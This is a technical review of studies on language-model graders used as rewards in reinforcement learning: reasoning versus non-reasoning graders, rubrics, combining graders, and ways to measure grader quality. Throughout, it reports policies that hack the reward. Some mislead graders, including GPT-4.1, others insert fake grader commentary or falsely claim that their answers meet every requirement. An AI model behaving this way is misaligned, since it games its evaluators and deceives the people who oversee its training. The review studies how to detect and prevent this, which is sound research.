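The 81 is the largest possible squared error, 9². If the reference grader gave a 7, a prediction of 6 earns 0.99, a prediction of 3 earns 0.80 and a prediction of 0 earns 0.40. An invalid score earns −1, which is worse than any valid prediction. This second stage mainly improved the formatting of the graders' outputs. After distillation alone, 5% to 10% of the outputs were malformed, for example because they never stopped, and reinforcement learning reduced that to below 1%.

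The software used the expected score as the policy's reward. This probably made a difference mainly with the non-reasoning graders, because their probabilities tend to stay more spread out.

The three policies were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, all already trained to follow instructions. Each policy then had up to 1,200 steps of group-relative training, with eight answers per question, on about 117,000 questions that had not been used for the graders. At different points in training, the reference grader scored each policy on 1,000 held-out questions.

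### With and without reasoning

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning grader ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own grader, while their scores from the reference grader peaked and then fell. Larger graders raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter grader didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the Llama policy for drifting from the original policy when training it with the 14B grader, but it hacked the reward at all four penalty strengths they tested.

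Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning graders also scored close to 9 with their own graders, but their scores from the reference grader kept rising too, fairly slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained on the smallest reasoning grader, with 1.7 billion parameters, still saw their reference scores decline, though the scores peaked higher and fell less severely than with the non-reasoning 1.7B grader.

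The graders' agreement with the reference grader on ordinary answers would not have predicted any of this. The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, on 738 test examples.

| Grader | Agreement | Policies under the reference grader |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
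| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Four of the six graders in the table led to hacking, including the one with the highest agreement. One of the other two had lower agreement than three of those four. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, so they were ordinary attempts at the task. After several hundred steps, a policy may be writing answers unlike any in that collection, and the agreement figure doesn't cover those answers.

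The rows with rubrics and without distillation come from experiments on why the reasoning graders did better. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric, a list of criteria, for each question, and the 14B non-reasoning grader received these rubrics both in its own training and while grading the policies. Rubrics raised an untrained grader's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. They raised the trained grader's agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7, and the policies trained against it still hacked the reward.

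The graders without distillation also reasoned before scoring, but they had learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, without training on GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought. At 4 billion parameters, skipping distillation lowered agreement by less than one point. Yet the policies trained against these graders behaved much like those trained against graders that didn't reason, earning high scores only from their own graders. Reasoning alone was therefore not enough to keep the reference grader's scores rising, and the graders also had to learn to reason as the reference grader did.

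Using the original Qwen3 4B as the reasoning grader, without training it on the reference grader's labels, worked little better. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but the reference grader's scores improved only to a limited extent.

### How much reasoning the grader needs

GPT-OSS-120B can reason at low, medium or high effort. Liu and colleagues distilled an 8B grader from each setting and trained policies against all three graders.

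| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the reference grader |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained on the low-effort grader reached high rewards soonest and hacked them most severely. The medium-effort grader produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they didn't match those from the high-effort grader. Going from 200 tokens to 982 raised agreement by only 3.3 points, so a developer who looked at agreement alone might well have chosen the grader that used fewer tokens.

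The comparison slightly favours longer reasoning. The training sets for the two lower-effort graders included only examples on which GPT-OSS-120B gave the same score as it did at high effort. That left about 125,000 examples for the low-effort grader, roughly a quarter fewer than for the other two. The high-effort grader was also the closest copy of the reference grader, which scored the policies at high effort.

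Because of its long reasoning, the grader used as many processors as training the policy did. At high effort, it needs nearly 8,000 tokens of reasoning to grade a group of eight answers. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on four machines with eight Nvidia A100 processors each and ran the reasoning grader on another four. A full run took about 120 hours, so grading used about 3,800 processor-hours, in addition to the computation needed to train the grader.

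Training took even longer when the grader compared answers in pairs. In a smaller experiment, an 8B grader chose the better of two answers, and each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the rest of its group. This took roughly six times as long as training with single scores. Reasoning raised the trained grader's accuracy from 90.0% to 94.8%, again measured against the reference grader's choices. As before, policies trained with the non-reasoning grader hacked it severely, while those trained with the reasoning grader earned rising scores from the reference grader.

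### What the high scores meant

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the high-scoring Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning grader and found that it had learned to mislead graders instead of answering better. It also misled GPT-4.1, which it had never trained against and which gave it 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. These experiments are therefore a weaker case for reasoning graders than their high scores suggest.

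That score is a win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the same test, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%, so an 8-billion-parameter model ranked above a leading commercial one. On the benchmark's other part, made up of difficult requests such as software problems, the policy scored only 39.1%. The Llama policy trained on pairwise comparisons scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts, almost level with o3, and Liu and colleagues attribute its scores to the same kind of behaviour. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did not do as well, perhaps because the original models differ.

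Policies trained against the reasoning graders still hacked the reward, but in a way that the reference grader, GPT-OSS-120B, couldn't detect. The non-reasoning graders had weaknesses that GPT-OSS-120B didn't share, so when policies exploited them, GPT-OSS-120B gave them lower scores. The reasoning graders were distilled from GPT-OSS-120B and had learned to judge as it did, probably with the same weaknesses. A policy that exploited one of these shared weaknesses could raise its score from both graders.

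This would also explain why distillation mattered so much. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference grader's reasoning is essential for a good reasoning grader, and that such detailed supervision may be better than scores alone. They may be right, but the reference grader also marks the final test, so a policy could score higher either because its own grader was better or because that grader copied the reference grader more closely. The sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 steps looks more like the discovery of a trick than steady improvement, and Liu and colleagues also took it as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy.

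GPT-OSS-120B already had instructions to look for manipulative answers, and OpenAI had trained it to resist some forms of manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times, adding rules aimed at this behaviour, but the reference grader still failed to detect it.

### Why a second grader may not help

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 50 good and 50 bad, and two graders each pass all the good answers and 10 of the bad ones. If the graders' mistakes are independent, about 2 bad answers pass both, so 96% of the answers that pass both are good. If the graders pass the same 10 bad answers, they agree on every answer, but only 83% of the answers that pass both are good, the same as with one grader.

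Training makes this worse because it can change the mix of answers. The policy gets a full reward for bad answers that both graders pass, so it may write more of them. If it ends up writing only those, both graders pass all 100 answers, and they agree perfectly even though none of the answers is good.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A better reference grader may therefore make mistakes more like those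 of other strong graders.

OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which makes a common weakness in the Meta and Yale study less surprising. GPT-4.1 otherwise looked like a fairly independent check because it was a different model, compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, and worked on different questions.

Studies of graders also find correlated errors. *OSReward* (2026) tested graders on the work of computer-using agents. The best graders agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa of about 0.71) and tended to fail on the same difficult cases. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single grader, and it cost several times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch found correlated errors even between language models and classifiers that write no text, and switching to each company's more expensive models didn't remove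 them.

Statistical methods that estimate graders' accuracy from how often they agree don't reliably catch shared errors either, because they usually assume that the graders' errors are independent once the correct answer is known. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this assumption fails exactly when models share errors, since a consistent shared error produces no contradiction to detect. A drop in the reference grader's score is therefore more informative than a rise. The drop in the non-reasoning runs revealed a real problem, but the rise in the reasoning runs could have come from better answers or from an error the graders shared.

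### A similar experiment with the opposite result

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar comparison on creative writing and found that graders without reasoning trained better policies. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the reference grader, to predict which of two stories received more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled pairs of stories to train smaller graders of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These graders chose the better of two new stories by the policy, and the policy learned from each choice by direct preference optimization.

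The reasoning graders were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the graders that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the reference grader. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight gaps were clearly above zero, allowing for uncertainty in the comparisons but not for variation between training runs. Policies trained on reasoning graders also fell further from their peak rating by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

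More accurate versions of the same grader weren't always better for training either. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning grader at several stages of its own training. The version from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, with 82.3%.

Two differences in design may explain why the studies disagree. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning graders by reinforcement learning alone, without having them copy another model's chains of thought. Reasoning graders trained this way led to hacking in the Meta and Yale experiments. The reference grader used by Raychev and colleagues also gave its verdict without reasoning, while GPT-OSS-120B, the reference grader in the Meta and Yale experiments, reasoned at length. In each study, the graders that worked most like the reference grader did best.

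One would expect that pattern if similarity to the reference grader matters more than reasoning itself. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility but did not test it. They had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the story from the policy trained without reasoning in 42 pairs (52.5%), which is too close to half to support either side. The highly rated stories also had an obvious flaw. At the peak of one run without reasoning, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line.

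### RLLM: better results on problems with known answers

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from RLLM, short for reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model. Most of the paper's authors work at Meta, and it appeared in the same month as the Meta and Yale study. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes RLLM as using reinforcement learning twice, once to train the grader and once to train the policy.

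The main policy was Qwen3-1.7B and the grader was Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model about 19 times as large. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the grader on mathematics problems whose answers a simple program can't check. The policy wrote 16 answers to each problem, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer correct or incorrect. From these they built 18,774 training examples, balanced between the two labels, and rewarded the grader with 1 for a verdict that matched the label and 0 otherwise. The grader then rewarded the policy on 3,000 further problems, without seeing any reference answers.

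The table shows each trained policy's average score on five mathematics competitions and its score on a set of physics problems. Each row is a different source of reward.

| Source of reward | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Skywork scalar reward model, 8B | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| AceMath scalar reward model, 7B | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8% | 17.8% |
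| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a grader | 43.4% | 18.8% |

Even a copy of the policy, prompted to reason about its own answers, was a better source of reward than scalar models four times its size. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning graders and the scalar models differ in training as well as format. A version of Qwen3-32B that gave its verdict without reasoning first would have been a closer comparison.

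Aggarwal and colleagues emphasize that the grader should train on the policy's own answers. Graders trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B improved on their own test sets, but the policies trained against them averaged 41.1% and 40.4% in mathematics, slightly below the 41.9% for the policy trained against the grader with no extra training. These results fit the problem with fixed test sets, which is that a grader can become more accurate on one model's answers without getting better at judging another's.

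The trained grader's advantage over the prompted one is less certain than it looks from the averages. Most of it comes from one competition, HMMT 2024, where the policy trained with the trained grader scored 33.3% and the policy trained with the prompted grader scored 26.7%. On the other four competitions, they averaged 45.9% and 45.7%. The improvement of both over the original policy, which averaged 38.2% on those four, is much more certain.

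Training the grader also didn't help when it was no stronger than the policy. Teaching Qwen3-1.7B to grade its own answers barely changed its grading accuracy, and the policy trained with it scored 37.8%, compared with 38.8% without the grader training. The same training made the 32B grader about 10 percentage points more accurate.

A more accurate grader did not always produce a better policy. Giving the trained 32B grader a reference answer made it about 10 points more accurate, but the resulting policy scored 43.2%, no better than the 43.4% without references. In a separate experiment on problems with complicated mathematical answers, the more accurate of two graders did produce the better policy. A small model trained to compare answers with a reference agreed with people on 82.7% of a set of difficult cases, and the policy it rewarded fell from an average of 13.3% to 9.5% across several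 benchmarks. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with people on 95.2% of the same cases, the policy rose to 31.8%.

### Whether RLLM's tests could have caught the same failure

The mathematics tests could have revealed a policy that had only learned to mislead its grader, because they have known numerical answers and a persuasive solution with the wrong number gets no credit. Such a policy's accuracy would have stayed flat or fallen. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a grader went from accepting 57% of a small policy's answers to accepting 91% while the policy's accuracy fell. The RLLM policy's accuracy instead rose from 45.2% to 57.9% on AIME 2024, one of the five competitions. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the grader's labels in both RLLM and the Meta and Yale study, but in RLLM it did not mark the mathematics tests.

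The physics test is slightly weaker evidence because o3 decided whether each final answer was correct. But o3 only had to compare each answer with a reference, and on 168 hard comparisons its verdicts matched people's 94% of the time. A grader that checks one expression against a known answer would also be harder for a policy to mislead than one that judges overall quality.

The open-ended tests could not have ruled out the same failure, because language models graded them too. Aggarwal and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and grader, with 1,000 requests from real users. The grader scored answers in pairs, each from 0 to 10, and an answer's reward was its average score. The policy's win rate rose from 39.2% to 49.2% on AlpacaEval, graded by GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard-V2, graded by GPT-4.1, it rose from 6.4% to 8.5% on difficult requests and from 6.9% to 14.7% on creative writing. The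 Llama policy had misled the same grader on the same benchmark.

Having the grader compare more answers at a time during training raised some of these scores. On the difficult requests, policies scored 5.3% when the grader judged answers one at a time, 8.5% with pairs and 10.1% with groups of three. On creative writing, pairs did best at 14.7%, and groups of three scored 13.1%. These tests would show the same gains whether the extra comparisons made the policy more useful to people or only better at getting high scores from language-model graders.

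These gains may be more genuine than the Llama policy's 89.6%, because they are much smaller and came from shorter runs. RLLM trained for at most 1,000 steps with 256 answers per step, or 256,000 answers. The Llama policy had written at least 700,000 by step 700, around the time its scores began to climb steeply. But a short run may stop before the policy finds a way to mislead the grader, and the same policy might find one if trained for longer.

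## How to tell whether the reward is good

A rising reward can mean better answers or reward hacking. To help tell them apart, a developer needs to measure four properties of the grader separately.

| Property | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with trusted verdicts | Have experts or a reference grader mark a sample of answers, and count the grader's wrong passes and wrong fails separately |
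| Separation within a group | Grade several of the policy's answers to each question, and check how many rewards tie and how far apart the others are |
| Repeatability | Grade the same answers several times, and compare the variation between calls with the variation between answers |
| Resistance to training | Train a policy against the grader, and follow its answers with a measure that doesn't supply the reward |

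A developer can measure agreement, separation and repeatability before training, on a few hundred answers. Measuring resistance takes a training run.

### An accurate grader that teaches nothing

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to each of 1,000 questions. It gets all eight right on 450 easy questions, all eight wrong on 450 hard ones, and four right on each of the remaining 100. One grader judges mostly by how hard the question looks. It passes every answer to the easy questions and the remaining 100, and fails every answer to the hard ones. Its verdicts are correct for 7,600 of the 8,000 answers, or 95%. But the eight answers to each question all get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing.

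Another grader makes random mistakes on 10% of the answers. It is less accurate, but on the 100 mixed questions it passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so the policy learns to favour the right ones. Its mistakes also create false differences in 57% of the other groups. These differences push the policy in random directions, so their effects mostly cancel over many updates.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a more general version of this point. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and compare it with the reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for answers the policy is likely to write:

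reward variance = ½ × average of (reward of one answer − reward of another)²

They show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. A reward model can rank every possible answer correctly and still have almost no variance if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the policy actually writes.

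They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a strong reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained five weaker reward models on its rankings, with different shares of the training pairs coming from the policy. A sixth gave exactly the same rankings as the strong model but with smaller gaps between rewards. The table shows four of the six.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on an existing dataset |
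|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six reward models, the policy's true improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed model, which Razin and colleagues built to demonstrate this effect. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where policies trained on the less accurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

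These runs used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the spread. Group-relative training does divide by the spread, which would stretch the compressed gaps back to full size, so a grader that ranks answers perfectly but with tiny gaps between scores should do much better there. But division can't separate exact ties, and it also stretches noise. The tie rate and the repeatability of small gaps are therefore more useful measurements for group-relative training than the raw variance.

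Separation also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model varied by policy. A public benchmark that gives each grader a single score can't show this variation.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, checked whether each criterion separated the policy's answers. Their method rewrites vague questions so that a model can write precise criteria for them. One user had asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A careless rewrite asked for the upper limit in a named 2018 guideline, and all four of the policy's sample answers failed all six of the resulting criteria. A better rewrite described a powerlifter with a particular test result, and some of the four answers met 10 of its 13 criteria while others failed them. They also kept only questions on which the policy's pass rate was between 20% and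 50%. Removing that filter lowered the trained policy's score on the difficult requests in Arena-Hard from 76.5 to 69.7.

### Repeatability and leniency

Variation between repeat calls does more harm when the real differences within a group are small. A simple measure is

reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between calls)

If the two variances are equal, the reliability is 0.5, and half of the reward's variance is noise. Averaging eight calls per answer cuts the noise variance to an eighth and raises the reliability to 0.89. The answers should come from the policy itself, as when testing the prompt.

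A grader can give the same verdict every time and still be too lenient or too strict. Zhang and colleagues compared five graders' verdicts with human verdicts on 100 criterion judgments. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. These mistakes affected only some answers, so they don't cancel within a group, and a policy can learn to write more of the answers that a lenient grader wrongly passes. The counts may understate the graders' errors, because the annotators could see the graders' labels and reasoning before deciding.

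### The same rubric with five graders

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, held the rubric fixed and changed only the grader. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on the medical questions and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. GPT-4o-mini then scored each trained policy on the English part of HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different company, rescored most of the same answers. The researchers measured answer length on 1,000 of the questions, with answers limited to about 1,000 tokens.

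| Training grader | HealthBench, scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by GLM-5.3-Flash | Average length (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | – | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 3,016 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – | 4,742 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 4,260 | 76% |
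| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 3,869 | 43% |

The policies trained with the best and worst graders score 0.043 apart, slightly more than the 0.039 gap between the worst and no training. GPT-4o-mini's first place is doubtful, however, because it was scoring a policy trained on its own rewards. When GLM-5.3-Flash did the scoring, that policy's score dropped by 0.031, well below the score of the policy trained with DeepSeek, which dropped by only 0.007.

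Training made the answers much longer with every grader for which Liu and colleagues reported lengths. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, nearly every answer ran to the limit, and the policy scored 0.208 on the length-limited test, below the untrained model's 0.266. When allowed up to 8,192 tokens, the same policy scored 0.322, well above the untrained model. The extra length wasn't necessary for a good score. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score on the limited test from 0.296 to 0.314.

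In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues replaced their training grader, Qwen3-235B, with a 32-billion-parameter open model, and the quality of the trained policy stayed essentially the same. They say this is because their criteria contain the knowledge needed to apply them. A grader can tell just by reading an answer whether it attributes water's expansion on freezing to hydrogen bonding, but it has to know the science to judge whether an explanation is "scientifically accurate". Four graders' average agreement with Claude Sonnet 4 (Cohen's kappa) was 0.72 on criteria that spell out their content and 0.61 on the others, although the others accounted for only 59 verdicts.

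The two studies also used their rubrics differently. In *QUBRIC*, the grader judged one criterion per call, and code combined the verdicts using fixed weights. In *Judging the Judges*, the grader saw an unweighted list and decided how much each item counted, leaving more room for two models to differ. One swap is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer with a weak grader may gain more from rewriting the criteria than from paying for a better model.

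### Weighting graders and dropping disputed answers

Liu and colleagues also tried to get a better reward by combining two graders. A policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's marks scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 achieved using each grader alone.

Averaging two graders' scores can reward the wrong answer. Suppose the graders give one answer 3 and 3, and another 5 and 2. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so training favours the disputed answer, even though it is the worse one if the stricter grader was right. In this research's later runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher mark in 99.6% of the disputed cases. One answer concluded that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required it to reject that. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96.

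The remedy, called RaRE, has two parts. The first gives more weight to a grader whose probabilities are concentrated on one score. For each grader, the code reads the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5 and computes their expected score and variance. Then

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

reward = (1/5) × sum of (confidence × expected score) / sum of confidences

If one grader is certain of a 4, its confidence is 1. If the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, its expected score is 3, its variance is 1 and its confidence is 0.5. The combined score is (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average, and the reward is 0.73.

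The second part removes answers on which the graders disagree too much:

disagreement = (highest score − lowest score) / 4

In the medical runs, the limit on disagreement was 0.30, or a gap of 1.2 points. When an answer exceeds the limit, the code replaces its reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on the policy. This happens to the bone-marrow answer, which has a disagreement of 0.76.

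| Reward | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Best single grader | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with dropping | 0.364 |

The full method also came first under GLM-5.3-Flash, with a score of 0.355. Its grading calls cost $4.46 for the whole run. Using GPT-4o as a single grader cost $18.42, and the resulting policy scored 0.335.

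The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues' confidence intervals for these scores cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs, which may be large. When they changed the disagreement limit for Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping 2% of answers lowered the score on the 1,000-question test from 0.314 to 0.273, while dropping 5% raised it to 0.330. Removing so few answers seems unlikely to do so much harm, and chance differences between runs are a likelier cause. On GPQA-Diamond, where they repeated the training five times, the method scored 0.412 and the best single grader 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

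Dropping the bone-marrow answer has another drawback if DeepSeek was right about it. A good reward would have pushed the policy away from that answer, while dropping it only prevents the policy from moving towards it. The method also can't remove mistakes that both graders make.

### Criteria that the grader wrongly credits

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can rise without the answers improving. The grader may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important, even if the grader applies every criterion correctly.

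To measure wrong credit, researchers at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded Qwen's answers using the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each subject.

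Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

The rate is the share of an answer's credited points that the whole panel rejects. If an answer gains credit for criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The rate also rose for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters when GPT-4o-mini was the grader.

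HealthBench scores assigned by GPT-4.1 support the panel's account. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. The weak grader improved the policy, but the developer should have stopped training less than halfway through the run.

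In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than GPT-OSS-120B. The length of the runs may explain the difference, since each involved grading 6,400 answers, compared with about a million in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. At step 50 of the medical runs, the two policies were level, at 0.2445 and 0.2447. A short trial therefore may not reveal the weakness that matters most in a long run.

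The grader wrongly gave credit in three ways, about equally often. It gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound criterion, treated something the answer only implied as stated, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria and writing out the exact claim should therefore help with both strong and weak graders.

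The panel may be wrong about some of these cases. On answers that medical and science experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. On a measure that balances passes and fails, it scored 80.2 and 80.1, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The weak grader is therefore worse than the strong one, but by less than the panel's verdicts imply, and some of the 15% to 28% may be disagreement between equally good graders.

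### What the rubric leaves out

A better grader can't correct a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

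On the panel's scale of 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. These changes suggest that the rubrics' weighting caused the lower ratings. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% on criteria about errors or unwanted content. A policy can meet more of the criteria that reward inclusion by adding material, but each extra claim may be false. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content. On HealthBench's questions, the panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own questions.

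The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either, because its prompt instructed the panel to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's short answers. The trained policy was better by HealthBench's criteria, and no humans compared the two sets of answers. The rubric and the panel's general standard reward different things, and a developer would need medical experts to judge which is closer to what patients need.

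Rubrics can also discourage honest uncertainty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't settle. In one example, an answer that stated a definite probability scored 64 points more than the honest answer. Adding criteria against a fault may help, but only if someone has already noticed the fault. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy began adding claims that its answers met every requirement. Two extra criteria in every task, which told the grader to look for such attempts, stopped this.

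### Tracking the grader's accuracy through a run

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind measured the grader's accuracy throughout training, because every update changes the policy's answers. They trained on mathematics problems with known answers, which they used only to check the grader's verdicts. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, graded each of the policy's answers eight times, and the reward was the share of passes.

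They measured the grader with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With TP and FP for right and wrong passes, and TN and FN for right and wrong fails,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose that early in training 50 of 100 answers are correct, and the grader passes 45 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.70. Later, 75 answers are correct, and the grader passes 74 of those and 22 of the 25 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 77%, but the MCC falls to 0.24 because the grader now catches only three of the 25 wrong answers.

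In the ordinary runs, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily and the policy's accuracy peaked, then declined. The policy had learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert commentary that seemed to come from the grader. The grader's own written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer could track the length of these evaluations even without an answer key.

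The proposed remedy is a debate in which the policy also plays a critic, arguing against the solution before the grader decides. If the solution's reward is r, the critic gets 1 − r. With the critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy kept its peak accuracy.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6% |
| Grader with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

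The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the grader alone and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable peak more important than the extra two points, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But the debate runs also learned more slowly, because they used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Part of the stability could be hacking that had yet to develop. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words.

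Testing on new questions didn't reveal the hacking. The gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller with the language-model grader than with the answer key, probably because a way of persuading the grader works on any problem, unlike a mathematical skill. In *QUBRIC*, by contrast, the gap widened to between 0.28 and 0.31 in the runs with poorly designed questions and stayed at 0.07 in the best run. A wide gap is a warning sign, but the reward can still be flawed when the gap is narrow.

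### A working procedure

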